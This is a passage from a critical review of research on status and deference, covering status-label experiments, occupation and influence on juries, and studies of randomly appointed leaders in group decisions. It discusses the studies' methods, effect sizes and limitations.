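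The labels meant nothing until the experimenters gave them a meaning in one of two ways. Some participants read about eight earlier volunteers who had done the "Moon Survival" task, in which people rank supplies by how useful they would be to stranded astronauts. The S2s among them had done very well, and the Q2s very badly. Other participants heard that S2s were more likely to earn advanced degrees, hold prestigious jobs, solve puzzles well and have high salaries.

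With both methods, S2s had a higher stay rate than Q2s on the contrast task. Among volunteers who had read about the earlier volunteers, the rate was 0.73 for S2s and 0.56 for Q2s. Among those given the social facts, it was 0.68 for S2s and 0.56 for Q2s. The difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

Bianchi and Walker asked whether the new status would last. They used the Moon Survival version with 100 women, 50 with each label. Everyone did two tasks, the contrast task and a "meaning insight" task in which they matched words from an invented language. For the second task, each woman got a new partner, again with the opposite label. Half did the contrast task first.

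| First task | Label | Stay rate, first task | Stay rate, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | S2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | Q2 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Meaning insight | S2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Meaning insight | Q2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The label had a large effect, accounting for about 46% of the variation between participants. The effect also carried over to a stranger and a different task, so it was not just a quirk of the first pairing. But the average gap between S2s and Q2s fell from 0.29 to 0.18, or from roughly six disagreements in 20 to fewer than four. Nearly all of the change came from the Q2s, whose average rate rose from 0.49 to 0.63.

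It isn't clear why the Q2s became more stubborn. Bianchi and Walker attribute the variation to task order in their abstract, but their own test of whether the weakening depended on task order found no significant effect (p = 0.28). Five women who did the contrast task first said afterwards that they thought they were much better at language than at spatial tasks. That might explain part of the jump from 0.49 to 0.69, although Bianchi and Walker rightly only suggest this. The tasks were too ambiguous for the Q2s to find out that they had been right.

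The experiment also took place in one session. Between the two tasks, participants answered questions about how S2s and Q2s compare in status, leadership, competence and knowledge. These questions probably reminded them of the labels just before they met the new partner, so the labels' effect might have faded faster without the reminder.

Neither S2/Q2 experiment included a group that received only the labels, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the story about the Moon task and how much, if any, came from having different labels. S2 was also always the better label. The experimenters chose abstract names to avoid any hint of rank, and they probably succeeded, but swapping the names for half of the participants would have shown whether they had.

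Bianchi and Walker's first task effectively replicates part of the 2011 experiment with students at another university, and the effect was in the same direction. The gap on the contrast task was 0.27, compared with 0.17 in the original. The two gaps differ by less than two standard errors, so chance could explain the difference. The replication is not independent, though, because Bianchi and Walker both worked on both experiments, and the same grant funded them. The ethics approval for the 2026 paper dates from July 2008, so the data may be much older than the paper.

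All the participants were women. Walker and colleagues note that Ridgeway's group found that women were slower than men to act on newly formed status beliefs, so the effect might be larger among men, but neither S2/Q2 experiment can test this.

### From "the label was random" to "the judgment is wrong"

People often cite these experiments as proof that status makes us misjudge ability. The argument has several steps:

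1. The experimenters assigned the label at random.
2. The people with the better label were therefore no abler, on average, than the others.
3. The raters knew this, or at least had no reason to think otherwise.
4. Nothing that the raters saw afterwards was evidence of a difference in ability.
5. The raters sincerely judged that the people with the better label were abler.
6. Their judgment was therefore an error.

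The first premise is true of all these experiments by design. The second follows from it, but only for averages at the moment of assignment. A particular questioner may have known more than her contestant, so nobody can say that a particular contestant was wrong. But contestants as a group can't be right to place questioners as a group 25 points above themselves.

People's abilities can also change after labels are randomly assigned. Humphrey's managers had read the manuals, so a clerk who thought his manager understood the office better was correct. The mistake is to infer that the manager was also more intelligent, since two hours with a manual doesn't change intelligence. Even the rating of future success might be accurate in a real firm, where someone promoted early by luck gains experience and contacts that lead to the next promotion.

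The kinds of label differ most on the third premise. In the quiz and the office, participants could see that the procedure was random. In the S2/Q2 experiments, they had good reason to believe it wasn't. Suppose that four of the eight earlier volunteers did well on the Moon Survival task and four did badly. If the labels had nothing to do with performance, the chance that the four who did well would be the four S2s is 1 in 70. Participants who concluded that S2s are better at the task were therefore reasoning well, although the data were false.

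Her next step is easier to criticise, because nobody had told her that Moon Survival has anything to do with judging black and white patterns. This is status generalization, and whether it is an error depends on how closely abilities are correlated in general. If people who do well on one puzzle tend to do somewhat better on others, some extra trust in an S2 is sensible.

Exclusions further weaken the third premise. Bianchi and Walker dropped 34 of their 134 recruits, some of them for being suspicious of the labels or the story attached to them. These participants came closest to realising that the label was random, so their behaviour would show whether a label works on someone who knows this.

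The fourth premise holds fairly well for the quiz, as long as almost anyone could have written the questions. It fails for any role that lets people show abilities not everyone has. If a randomly chosen manager handles a difficult client well, her colleagues have learned something about her, although they should remember that the clerk never got the chance. Block and Funder found that the adolescents who showed the quiz effect most strongly tended to be better adjusted socially. This suggests that taking roles at face value may do people little harm in ordinary life, where roles are usually not random, though it doesn't make the adolescents' ratings of the questioner accurate.

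In both S2/Q2 experiments, participants rated the two groups as they thought most people would, and then gave their own view. Walker and colleagues' participants said most people would rate S2s 1.7 points above Q2s on a seven-point scale of competence, but their own ratings put S2s only 0.45 points higher. In Bianchi and Walker's experiment, the gap was 2.2 points for most people and 0.56 points for participants' own ratings. The gaps in participants' own ratings were about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, respectively.

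These effects are modest, similar in size to one from an experiment that used real signs of status. In *The influence of signs of social class on compassionate responses*, people judged a man with signs of higher social class to be 0.42 standard deviations more competent than one with signs of lower class. They also found him warmer, which suggests that some of the difference in perceived competence came from general liking.

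Walker and colleagues suggest that participants may have been hiding how much they believed in the labels, since it's awkward to tell a researcher that you think less of a whole group. Or they may have meant what they said. Someone who doubts that S2s are more able can still expect everyone else to believe it, and may defer because she assumes her partner expects her to.

The women's ratings of themselves and their partners fit that reading. After the contrast task, Walker and colleagues asked each participant to compare her own ability at the task with her partner's on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant equal and higher numbers favoured herself. The average was about 6.2 among women with the better label and 5.7 among those with the worse one, so even the second group, on average, thought themselves slightly better at the task than the partners they had been deferring to. Bianchi and Walker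 found a smaller tilt in the same direction. The worse label lowered women's opinion of themselves relative to their partners, but on average they did not rate their partners as more able in either experiment.

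## Occupation and influence in juries

In the experiments with invented labels, the partner was a stranger who could send a choice but no reasons. Jurors spend hours or days in one room, argue face to face and have real occupations. If a surgeon still gets her way more often than a bus driver there, her status influences the other jurors even when they have a lot of other information about her.

Juries suit the question in other ways too. Jurors all hear the same testimony and have one vote each. Most are strangers who will never meet again, so they have little power over each other. Few verdicts depend on anything a juror learned at work. Where the law requires unanimity, a disagreement ends only when somebody changes their vote or the jury hangs. The drawback is that nobody knows for certain what the right verdict was, so jury studies can show who gets their way but rarely whether that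 person was right.

### The Chicago mock trials

Systematic research on juries began in 1953 with the Chicago Jury Project at the University of Chicago. In 1955 the public learned that several real jury deliberations in a federal court had been audio-recorded. According to *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, the resulting protests led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. Most later researchers have studied mock juries or questioned real jurors afterwards.

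The Chicago mock juries were fairly realistic. The researchers drew jurors from the real jury rolls, had a judge instruct them, and played them a recorded trial in a court setting. Erlanger, in *Jury Research in America*, considered this a good simulation, with the advantage that many juries could hear the same case.

In 1957, Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins published the project's best-known study of occupation, based on a civil case. Jurors with higher-status occupations took a larger part in the discussion, and the others chose them as foreman more often. Rita Simon found the same two patterns when mock juries heard a criminal case with an insanity defence. Status generalization predicts both patterns, even though owning a business does not generally help anyone judge a damages claim or a defendant's sanity.

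According to Erlanger, high-status jurors tended to sit at the head of the table, and people who sat there talked more and became foreman more often, whatever their status. Some of the influence that seems to come from a juror's job may therefore come from where the juror sits. But the choice of seat itself depends on status if businessmen feel entitled to the head of the table and labourers don't.

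Strodtbeck and Mann (1956) studied the same kind of mock trial and found the usual differences between men and women in the jury room. Two reports on the criminal case differ on whether men participated more. Marder (1987), in *Gender Dynamics and Jury Deliberations*, nonetheless concluded from the mock-jury research that women participate significantly less than men.

In the Chicago work, jurors' influence didn't simply rise with their status. In the insanity trial, jurors with more education talked more, but those with a high school education were the most influential, ahead of both college graduates and those who had left after grade school. Businessmen and skilled labourers had more influence than people in other occupations, even though skilled labourers have lower status than most professionals. Unskilled labourers and housewives had particularly little influence.

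Strodtbeck and colleagues also found that upper-class jurors thought better of lower-class jurors after deliberating with them. This is consistent with the idea that people rely on occupation when they know little else about each other, and less once they have heard each other argue.

### Choosing a foreperson

The choice of foreperson is useful evidence because juries usually make it before anyone has had time to show ability. Of the 70 mock juries that Diamond and Casper studied in 1992, about two thirds chose a foreperson within the first ten statements, and 90% within the first twenty. At that point jurors know little about each other beyond their clothes, accents and perhaps jobs. Some juries explicitly mentioned occupation, education or expertise while choosing.

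However, the choice of foreperson also depends on who wants the job. Strodtbeck and Lipinski (1985) found that forepersons tended to have higher socioeconomic status, and that the juror who first brought up the need for a foreperson often became one. In the study *Forepersons and Juries*, only about a fifth of jurors said they wanted the role. The others said they lacked the knowledge or skill. If the bus driver gives this reason, he may have the same low expectation of himself that the others would have had, or he may simply not want the job.

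Real juries show similar patterns. Sprain, Black and Gastil (2019), in *First among Strangers*, surveyed people who reported for jury duty in King County, Washington, in 2004. They compared the forepersons of 206 trials with 1,978 other jurors. The median juror had a college degree, while the median foreperson had some graduate education. Women made up 40% of the forepersons but 52% of the other jurors.

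The gap between the sexes used to be much wider. Beckham (1975), in *Achievement Orientation and Learned Helplessness in Women*, counted 14 women among the elected foremen of 155 Texas juries, when chance would have produced about 71. A man on a Texas jury was therefore between eight and nine times as likely as a woman to become foreman, compared with about one and a half times in King County. The two samples differ in place as well as date, so the size of the change over time is uncertain, but a drop this large probably reflects a real decline.

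Class differences appear outside the United States too. In *Social Psychology of Selecting Jury Forepersons*, Deosaran (1993) studied 123 jurors from 12 trials in Trinidad and Tobago to find out why juries disproportionately choose middle- and upper-class forepersons.

In King County, forepersons differed from other jurors most clearly in political self-efficacy, the belief that one can understand and affect politics (t = 4.42, compared with 3.57 for education and 3.46 for sex). They did not know significantly more about politics, so confidence seems to have mattered more than knowledge, although political knowledge is only a rough guide to how well someone would run a jury. Sprain and colleagues tested each trait separately, and educated people tend to be more confident, so we can't tell from these results whether jurors were responding to education, confidence, or whoever spoke up first.

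### Status on 302 real juries

Cornwell and Hans (2011), in *Representation through Participation*, looked for effects of status in real deliberations. They used questionnaires from 2,189 jurors on 302 juries, which had heard felony cases in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2000 and 2001. Each juror answered the question "How much did you participate in the jury deliberations?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal). The answers averaged 5.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

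The table gives the differences from their model that includes age, sex, race, education and income together.

| Comparison | Difference on the 7-point scale | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less, against postgraduate study | −0.17 | Borderline |
| Some college, against postgraduate study | −0.23 | No |
| College degree, against postgraduate study | −0.11 | Yes |
| Highest income band, against lowest | +0.19 | Borderline |
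| Women, against men | −0.05 | Yes |
| Black jurors, against white jurors | +0.41 | No |
| Hispanic jurors, against white jurors | −0.02 | Yes |

Social class still mattered, but not much. The largest difference between education levels is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Adding jurors' age, sex, race, education and income to the model reduces the unexplained variation among jurors on the same jury from 1.427 to 1.405, or by about 1.5%, so knowing these characteristics would hardly help you predict how much a juror will say she talked.

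The difference between men and women had disappeared everywhere except Los Angeles. There, most of it came from Asian American jurors, among whom women averaged 4.7 and men 5.7. Contrary to what Cornwell and Hans expected, 47% of black jurors chose the top of the scale, compared with 28% of white jurors. In earlier research on small groups, members of racial minorities had often received fewer chances to speak.

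Cornwell and Hans overstate the evidence that black jurors participated more whatever the defendant's race. In their model that lets the participation gap vary with the defendant's race, the gap is about 0.46 when the defendant is black but only 0.19 (standard error 0.12) when he isn't, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Many black jurors may have felt that they had something particular to contribute when the defendant was black, which would be a reason to speak up unrelated to general expectations about ability.

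These results have two major limitations. They test the Chicago finding only indirectly, because the models include education and income but not occupation, and data problems kept Cornwell and Hans from including who was foreperson. Jurors also rated their own participation, and a third chose the highest possible answer, so the scale can't distinguish jurors who spoke often from those who spoke almost constantly.

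Cornwell and Hans find some support in a study by Mary Rose and colleagues that taped real civil juries in Arizona, because it also found that status affects participation. But men spoke more than women in the taped juries, whereas the questionnaires show no such gap in Maricopa County. Civil and criminal juries may differ, or women may rate the same amount of talking higher than men do. If jurors rate themselves against what they think is normal for someone like them, self-ratings will understate the effect of status.

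*Status on Trial* (York and Cornwell, 2006) came closer to measuring influence by using jurors' reports of who else on the jury had been influential. Forepersons stood out as influential, and they were disproportionately men with higher-status occupations. According to Cornwell and Hans's summary of the study, jurors who said they had participated more were also more likely to seem influential to others, regardless of sex, race or class. A bus driver would therefore gain influence by talking, as a surgeon would. On this evidence, status may work largely by determining who talks, but the surgeon could still have more influence if both talked equally.

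### Talking and persuading

Most of the evidence so far concerns participation, which is easier to measure than influence. In Cornwell and Hans's data, jurors' ratings of their own participation and influence had a correlation of 0.42, so one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. The true link is probably weaker, because jurors gave both ratings on the same questionnaire, and someone with a high opinion of herself would tend to rate herself highly on both.

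Sometimes talking more even goes with losing. White jurors in Cornwell and Hans's study said they participated more when fewer people shared their initial view. The model predicts a rating of 5.8 for a white juror who begins alone and 5.2 for one who begins in a group of twelve. This gap of 0.6 is more than twice as large as any educational difference in the table. It makes sense, because someone who disagrees with everyone has to do all the arguing for that side. But small minorities usually lose, so the amount a juror talks can reflect how badly things are going. (Black jurors showed no such drop. Their ratings rose very slightly with the number who agreed with them.)

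A better test would keep the words the same and change only the speaker. *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors' Influence but Decreases Female Jurors' Influence* (2016) did this with the speaker's sex in a mock-jury experiment. Participants received the same arguments from a man or a woman, expressed with or without anger. Anger made participants doubt their own view when the speaker was a man, but made them more confident in it when the speaker was a woman. Since the arguments were identical, the difference at least partly fits the definition of deference. To test occupation the same way, researchers would have to give a surgeon and a bus driver the same script.

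Researchers can also measure influence in civil cases by asking each juror to write down a preferred award privately before deliberation. Diamond and Casper found that the foreperson's preferred award correlated twice as strongly with the jury's final award as other jurors' preferred awards did. Before deliberation, forepersons had been no closer to their jury's average than anyone else, so juries seem to have moved towards their forepersons rather than merely picked people with typical views.

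Fellow jurors also rated forepersons as more influential, giving them an average of 5.49, compared with 4.66 for other jurors. A gap remained after Diamond and Casper accounted for forepersons speaking more than twice as many words. But when Hastie and colleagues studied 726 mock jurors in Denver, they found almost no difference between the correlations for forepersons (0.29) and for other jurors (0.26). Forepersons' influence may depend on the case or on how the jury runs its discussion.

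*Effects of Authority on Decisions of Mock Jurors* (2015) used a confederate as foreperson, varied the confederate's attitude to the defendant, and found that this affected the other jurors' final votes. But there were only 33 other jurors, and jurors who deliberate together influence each other, so the experiment provides less independent evidence than its sample size suggests. It also had no comparison with an ordinary juror who pushed the same view, so it does not show whether being foreperson made any difference.

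### The jurors who talk and then give way

Paul Dow's 1977 dissertation is the clearest contrary evidence. Dow sent questionnaires to 454 jurors from 43 criminal trials in Syracuse, New York, and received 194 replies. Managers and proprietors tried to influence others no more than jurors in lower-status occupations, such as clerical workers, did. Jurors with more education tried slightly more often, but were also more likely to change their own verdicts.

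This last result is the opposite of what happens in laboratory experiments using the two-answer procedure, where people with higher status keep their first answer more often. Dow described the typical higher-status juror as a "Contributor–Abdicator", someone who contributes to the discussion and then gives way. The dissertation suggests that findings from small groups may not carry over to juries, because a court treats all jurors as equals whatever their sex, education or occupation.

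That explanation is plausible, since a judge who tells jurors that their views count equally gives them a reason to disregard occupation. But Dow's data are weak evidence, because fewer than half of the jurors replied, leaving between four and five per trial, and people may misremember how they changed their minds or make the story neater than it was.

Counts of changed verdicts are also hard to interpret, because whether a juror changes her vote depends heavily on whether she began in the minority. If a jury starts at nine to three and ends unanimous for the majority's verdict, three people have changed their votes, whatever their occupations. If educated jurors in Syracuse happened to disagree with the majority more often, they would have changed their votes more often even if everyone deferred to them a little. A fairer test would compare jurors who started in minorities of the same size,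 to see whether those with higher status held out longer or won more people over.

### When the first majority decides

As part of the Chicago project, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 real trials and reconstructed the first ballot. The side with the majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time, a result Devine and colleagues call one of the most robust in jury research. Erlanger concluded that the decision is in effect made before the jury enters the jury room, and that researchers should study how status affects jurors' initial leanings rather than their discussion.

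The 90% figure limits how much status can matter. If a jury votes before deliberating, the discussion that follows, including any deference to surgeons, can reverse the result in fewer than one case in ten.

But jurors' views can change between entering the jury room and casting a first ballot. Cornwell and Hans asked when each jury first voted, on a scale where 1 meant at the beginning, 2 meant within the first ten minutes and 3 meant early in the deliberations. The average was 3.0, so a typical jury had already been talking for a while. Someone who spoke first and at length could have helped to create the majority that later won. Erlanger's conclusion would follow only if jurors had voted before talking to each other.

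The objection also applies mainly to verdicts with two options. A civil jury that has agreed the defendant is liable still has to settle on a sum, and the jurors may each favor a different one, leaving no majority to follow. Individual jurors can then have more influence, which may be why Diamond and Casper could detect the foreperson's effect on awards.

Status can also affect verdicts through jurors' initial leanings. In Simon's study of the insanity defence, jurors with a college education, a high income or a high-status occupation were more inclined to convict. Erlanger suggests that if such jurors also talk more and become forepersons more often, convictions are likely to increase. This pattern also makes influence hard to measure, because a surgeon may seem to have persuaded the other professionals on the jury when they already shared her view.

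### Status or skill?

Educated jurors may deserve some of their influence, because they might follow expert testimony better or remember more of the judge's instructions. Hastie and colleagues found in Denver that forepersons remembered the instructions better than other jurors did. In Diamond and Casper's mock juries, people who had taken a statistics course were three times as likely to become foreperson, and forepersons who hadn't taken one seemed no more influential than anyone else. On those juries, the position brought little influence without the training or whatever else goes with taking such a course.

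If educated jurors talk more mainly because they are more skilled with evidence, the gap in participation should be wider in complicated cases. Cornwell and Hans found no sign that the effects of jurors' characteristics varied with the complexity of the case. Skill also does not easily explain why Simon's college graduates had less influence than people who had stopped at high school. Neither result rules skill out, because Cornwell and Hans measured participation, not the quality of what people said, and Simon's finding comes from a single kind of trial.

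Cornwell and Hans offer a third possibility, that people with professional jobs have more practice. They spend more time in meetings and are used to stating and defending a position. The surgeon may talk more than the driver because she does it every week, even if she is no better at spotting a lying witness and the other jurors don't think she is. Surveys of real jurors can't separate the effect of practice from deference, because jurors with higher status also tend to have more education, income and practice.

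To separate them, an experimenter has to choose who gets the prestige. Bevan and colleagues tried this in 1958 by planting confederates of different status as foremen of mock juries made up of students and local volunteers. They got inconsistent results on whether a foreman's prestige mattered.

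## Experiments with appointed leaders

Bevan's planted foremen had occupations as well as the role of foreman, and jurors may have thought that people in prestigious occupations tend to have good judgment. An experimenter can rule this out by choosing the leader by lot and asking a question on which the leader knows no more than anyone else. If people still follow the leader, they must be responding to something other than knowledge. This could be the leader's title, the leader's place in the group, or a guess about what everyone else will do.

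### Following a leader on a coin toss

In *Leadership heuristic*, Cavalcanti, Grossman and Khalil (2023) tested an extreme case by having leaders suggest the outcome of a fair coin toss, which nobody can predict through expertise. About a third of decisions followed the suggestion, even though doing so lowered the follower's pay.

Following a leader can cost money when every guess is equally likely to be right. In an invented example, a correct guess earns a participant $10 if she makes it herself and $8 if she takes the leader's. She is right half the time either way, so following lowers her average pay from $5 to $4.

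Because following the leader costs money, a participant who understood the rules and cared only about money would never follow, so the rate of following should be compared with zero. If following were free, someone who ignored the leader would still name the same side half the time, and agreement in a third of decisions would be below chance.

Zero is a little too strict, since some people answer carelessly. If careless participants choose at random between following and not following, two-thirds of decisions would have to be careless to produce the whole result, which seems unlikely. But if one decision in five was careless, about 10 of the 33 percentage points would come from carelessness.

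In some treatments the leader had information or an ability that was irrelevant to the coin toss. Status characteristics theory predicts that neither should influence people who are sure that no ability helps in guessing a toss. Participants who follow the leader anyway may not be sure. Some may think that leaders are lucky, or that a person who has just guessed three tosses correctly is on a streak. These participants are deferring, because they expect the leader's guess to be better. Others may not want to choose, and would follow anybody. Telling the two groups apart requires comparing how often participants follow the leader with how often they follow the same suggestion from someone without a title.

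### Leaders marked by a gold border

*Bringing Leaders of Network Sub-Groups Closer Together Does Not Facilitate Consensus* (Jones and Christakis, 2024) compared people with and without a title in an online game with 3,456 participants. They played in 216 groups of 16, each split into two teams of eight. Players chose red or blue, could change at any time, and saw the current colours of only a few neighbours. The game ended when all 16 showed the same colour. Members of the team that preferred that colour earned $1.25 each, and members of the other team earned $0.75 each. If the group hadn't agreed after five minutes, nobody earned a bonus. There was a further bonus for speed.

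The experimenters randomly picked a leader for each team and marked the leader with a gold border on the neighbours' screens. Leaders had no extra information or powers, and their positions were no more central than those of other players. The table gives the estimated share of time that players showed the other team's colour.

| Neighbours showing the other team's colour | Player's leader not among them | Player's leader among them |
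|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 21% |
| 2 | 30% | 39% |
| 3 | 45% | 57% |

When the leader was not involved, having two neighbours who showed the other team's colour instead of one raised a player's figure by about 17 points. Replacing an ordinary neighbour with the leader raised it by 8 or 9 points when one or two neighbours showed the other team's colour, and by about 12 when three did. The gold border therefore had roughly half the effect of an extra neighbour in the first two cases and more than half in the third.

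The label may not explain all of that gap. The experimenters randomised who led, but not which colour the leaders showed. Leaders followed their neighbours more often than comparable non-leaders did. When four neighbours showed the other team's colour, leaders showed it 77% of the time and non-leaders 61%. A leader's colour may therefore have been a slightly better sign of where the group was heading, and players may have noticed this.

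In two thirds of the groups, the software also occasionally misreported ordinary players' colours, but never leaders'. On average, at most one link in ten carried a false report, too few to explain most of the gap. Jones and Christakis preregistered their tests of whether groups reached agreement, but their analysis of individual players was exploratory.

### When following anyone pays

A bigger problem with using the colour game as evidence of deference is that neither colour is correct. A player who thinks her leader is a fool should still copy him if she expects her teammates to, because she gets no bonus unless everyone agrees. She gives his judgment no weight and uses the gold border only to coordinate with her teammates, as two friends who lose each other in a station might both head for the clock.

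Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point, and even useless knowledge can serve as one. *Ascribing Leadership for Solving Coordination Problems with Asymmetric Information* reports experiments in which one player had extra information about the payoffs of each strategy. Participants chose to follow a partner whose information was relevant and whose interests matched their own. But even when the extra information couldn't help them earn more, they still used it to settle who should lead.

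Many real cases mix deference with coordination. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied a joint venture with uncertain returns, in which each person's investment was worth more if the others invested too. They use the term "social credibility" for a leader's ability to convince followers both that conditions are favourable and that others will take the leader's advice. A follower may invest because she trusts the leader's view of the conditions, which is deference, or only because she expects the others to invest, which is coordination.

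A simple check is whether following would still make sense if nobody else did it. In the colour game it wouldn't. But a guess about a coin is no more likely to be right because other people share it. The cleanest experiments therefore use questions with a right answer and pay each person for their own accuracy.

### Estimation teams

Buechel, Klößner and colleagues (2018) paid people this way in *The Strength of Weak Leaders*. At the University of Hamburg, 176 participants worked in teams of four on factual questions whose answers were percentages, such as voter turnout or the share of water in a vegetable. Each person answered every question six times. Between rounds, the leader saw all four members' answers and confidence, while the other three saw only their own and the leader's.

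The experimenters chose some leaders by lot and others for having been the most accurate or the most confident in the team on a similar earlier question. They always told the team which method they had used. Every team had random leaders for four questions. For the other four, half of the teams had leaders chosen for accuracy and half had leaders chosen for confidence.

Buechel and colleagues then estimated how much each person's first answer contributed to the followers' final ones. Under a random leader, a follower gave 57% of the weight to his own first answer, 27% to the leader's, and 17% to the average of the other two followers'. The leader's share rose to 47% when the leader was chosen for confidence, and was similar when the leader was chosen for accuracy. If the leader's first guess at voter turnout had been 10 points higher, a follower's final guess would have been about 2.7 points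 higher under a random leader and 4.7 points higher under one chosen for confidence.

The random leader's 27% share is close to the 25% that would be appropriate for each answer if all four people were equally well informed. Even so, random leaders had about three times as much influence as either of the other two followers, whose shares were about 8% each. This extra influence probably comes from the network, because followers never saw one another's answers and could learn from each other only through the leader's next answer. A person at the center of a network can have more influence than the others even when everyone knows he was chosen at random.

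A share of 47% would be right only for an unusually good leader, one whose typical error is about 39% smaller than the others', assuming that the four people's errors are independent and nobody tends to guess too high or too low. The leaders chosen for confidence were not much better informed than their teammates. Confidence was a poor guide in general. Participants gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer, but 91% of participants missed it on at least two of the eight questions.

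Random selection sometimes made the most confident member the leader, which allowed Buechel and colleagues to separate the effect of having a confident leader from the effect of announcing that he was chosen for his confidence. Followers gave a randomly chosen confident leader little or no extra weight, although they could see how confident he was. Telling the team that he was chosen for his confidence increased his influence. It also made the error in the team's average answer roughly 40% larger than under an equally confident leader whom the team thought was chosen at random.

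It is less certain that choosing confident leaders does harm overall, since the benefit of a confident leader partly offsets the damage from the announcement. Teams with confident leaders did worse than teams with random leaders on all three main measures of error, but only the difference in how well the four answers bracketed the truth was clearly more than chance. The evidence for differences in individual error (p = 0.11) and in the error of the team's average (p = 0.075) was weaker. Buechel, Klößner and colleagues (2019) state more firmly in the published version that teams with random leaders "even outperform" those with confident ones.

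Leaders chosen for accuracy started with better answers than randomly chosen leaders, but their teams' final answers were no more accurate. Buechel and colleagues suggest that losing the other members' knowledge may have offset the benefit of listening to a better-informed person. Their estimate is too imprecise to settle the question, since the data are compatible with accurate leaders reducing individual errors by about 13% or increasing them by about 22%. A firm that chose its managers at random because of this result would be taking a considerable risk.

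The design may also exaggerate people's low opinion of choosing leaders by lot. Each team tried both methods in one session, so a leader chosen by lot may have seemed less impressive next to one chosen for a reason. No team worked without a leader, so the experiment can't show whether a random leader is better than none.

### When the leader can argue

Buechel's leaders could send only numbers, but Richey and Brosnan (2011), in *Social Network Hierarchy and Rational Group Decision Making*, let people talk. They gave 176 undergraduates a well-known puzzle about a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student with strong views on social justice. The students had to say whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely because it includes the second, but in the original study more than 80% of people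 chose the second.

Everyone answered alone and then joined a group of five strangers. In some groups the experimenter announced a leader, chosen at random from the members who had answered correctly. In others the leader came from those who had answered wrongly, and the remaining groups had no leader. After up to 20 minutes of discussion, everyone answered again. A correct answer earned $10 even if the rest of the group disagreed, so people had no financial reason to go along with a leader they thought was wrong.

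Members tended to move towards the leader's answer to the puzzle, whether it was right or wrong.

However, the experimenters also told leaders to explain their reasoning. A student who hears a good explanation of why the first option includes the second may change her mind regardless of who gives it. The groups also differed in what their members knew. If 20% of people solve the puzzle alone, about a third of five-person groups without a leader would contain nobody who had solved it, whereas a group with a correct leader always had at least one person who had.

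When the leader was wrong, it is less convincing to say that a sound argument persuaded the group, because there was no sound argument for his answer. But the wrong answer is also the one most people find natural, and a fluent defence of it could persuade people even if the speaker had no title. A fairer comparison would also ask one ordinary member of each leaderless group to explain his answer.

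### Credit and blame

People often follow randomly selected leaders without thinking well of them. Buechel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Haslam and colleagues (1998), *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, in which groups set priorities in an imaginary survival situation, such as the aftermath of a plane crash. Groups with randomly selected leaders could perform better than others, but members often rated these leaders as less effective than formally selected ones.

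The reason for the better performance is unclear. Members may have felt freer to disagree with a leader chosen at random, which would fit what happened in the Hamburg teams. Those teams only partly support this explanation, though, because their random leaders did no better than leaders chosen for accuracy.

*The Illusion of Leadership* (2001) reports experiments in which leaders got credit or blame for something they had no control over. Participants played a coordination game in which everyone did best if the whole group chose the efficient action. Earlier research had found that small groups nearly always manage this and large groups rarely do. Size matters because every member has to choose the efficient action. If each person independently has a 90% chance of doing so, a pair will succeed 81% of the time, but a group of ten will succeed only 35% of the time.

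After two or three rounds, the experimenters picked one participant at random as leader and told that person to make a speech urging everyone to choose the efficient action. As the experimenters expected, participants credited leaders of small groups for success and blamed leaders of large groups for failure. Since chance decided who led which group, leaders of large groups could not have been worse on average. Contestants in the Stanford quiz made the same error when they gave the questioner credit for an advantage that came with the role.

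In a second experiment, participants could vote to replace their leader at a small cost to themselves, and did so more often in large groups. These votes are weaker evidence of misplaced blame than the ratings. A member of a failing group might think no worse of the old leader but still pay for a new one, because a new speech gives everyone a chance to start again together.

In the coordination game people judged leaders by results, but in the survival task leaders whose groups did better could still get lower ratings. This may be because players in a coordination game learn from their payoffs whether they have coordinated, whereas people who have just ranked survival supplies can't tell how well they did unless someone scores their list. Without a score, they may judge the leader by how he or she was chosen.

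Ratings can also depend on the leader's gender. Eckel, Gangadharan and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gender Leadership Gap*, found that male and female leaders improved their groups' results by similar amounts. But when the winner took all the earnings, women got lower ratings than men for identical advice. The bias disappeared when group members shared the earnings equally.

### What a lottery does to a leader's standing

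Followers who know that a leader was chosen by lottery have one less reason to think well of her, since nobody picked her for her ability. The Hamburg followers seem to have reasoned this way, because they gave leaders much more weight when they heard that the leaders had been chosen for accuracy or confidence. The lower ratings in the survival task are also consistent with this reasoning.

Choosing a leader by lottery doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions from what happens afterward, as the contestants did in the Stanford quiz. The leader can also keep influencing people who see nothing special in her, either because she is at the center of the network or because everyone needs someone to follow.

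These results don't contradict the mere position effect. That effect concerns people with higher and lower titles, whereas the survival study compared random leaders with selected ones. Members could think a random leader more capable than themselves but less capable than a selected leader.

Even elected leaders don't always have more influence than ordinary members. *Follow the leader?* (Ambler, Godlonton and Recalde, 2021) reports an experiment on risk taking with existing groups in rural Malawi. Before making their own decisions, some participants saw the choice of their group's elected leader, some that of a leader from outside the group, and some that of a random peer. The peer had the most influence, followed by the elected leader and then the outside leader. How much risk to take depends on a person's circumstances, and participants may have thought a peer's were more like their own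 than a leader's.

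## Does status in one field bring influence in another?

The elected leaders in Malawi had status in their own groups, but on a question about risk they influenced members less than an ordinary peer did. People often assume that fame brings influence in other fields. They might expect a patient to buy a pension fund that a celebrated surgeon recommends, but to ignore the same tip from a bus driver. Philosophers have asked whether experts should give opinions outside their field, but this section covers whether people follow those opinions.

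### What counts as carry-over

The claim is that standing earned in field A raises a person's influence in field B by more than their likely ability in B justifies. Some added influence is justified because abilities in different fields tend to be correlated. If the correlation is r, someone z standard deviations above average in A will be, on average, about r × z standard deviations above average in B.

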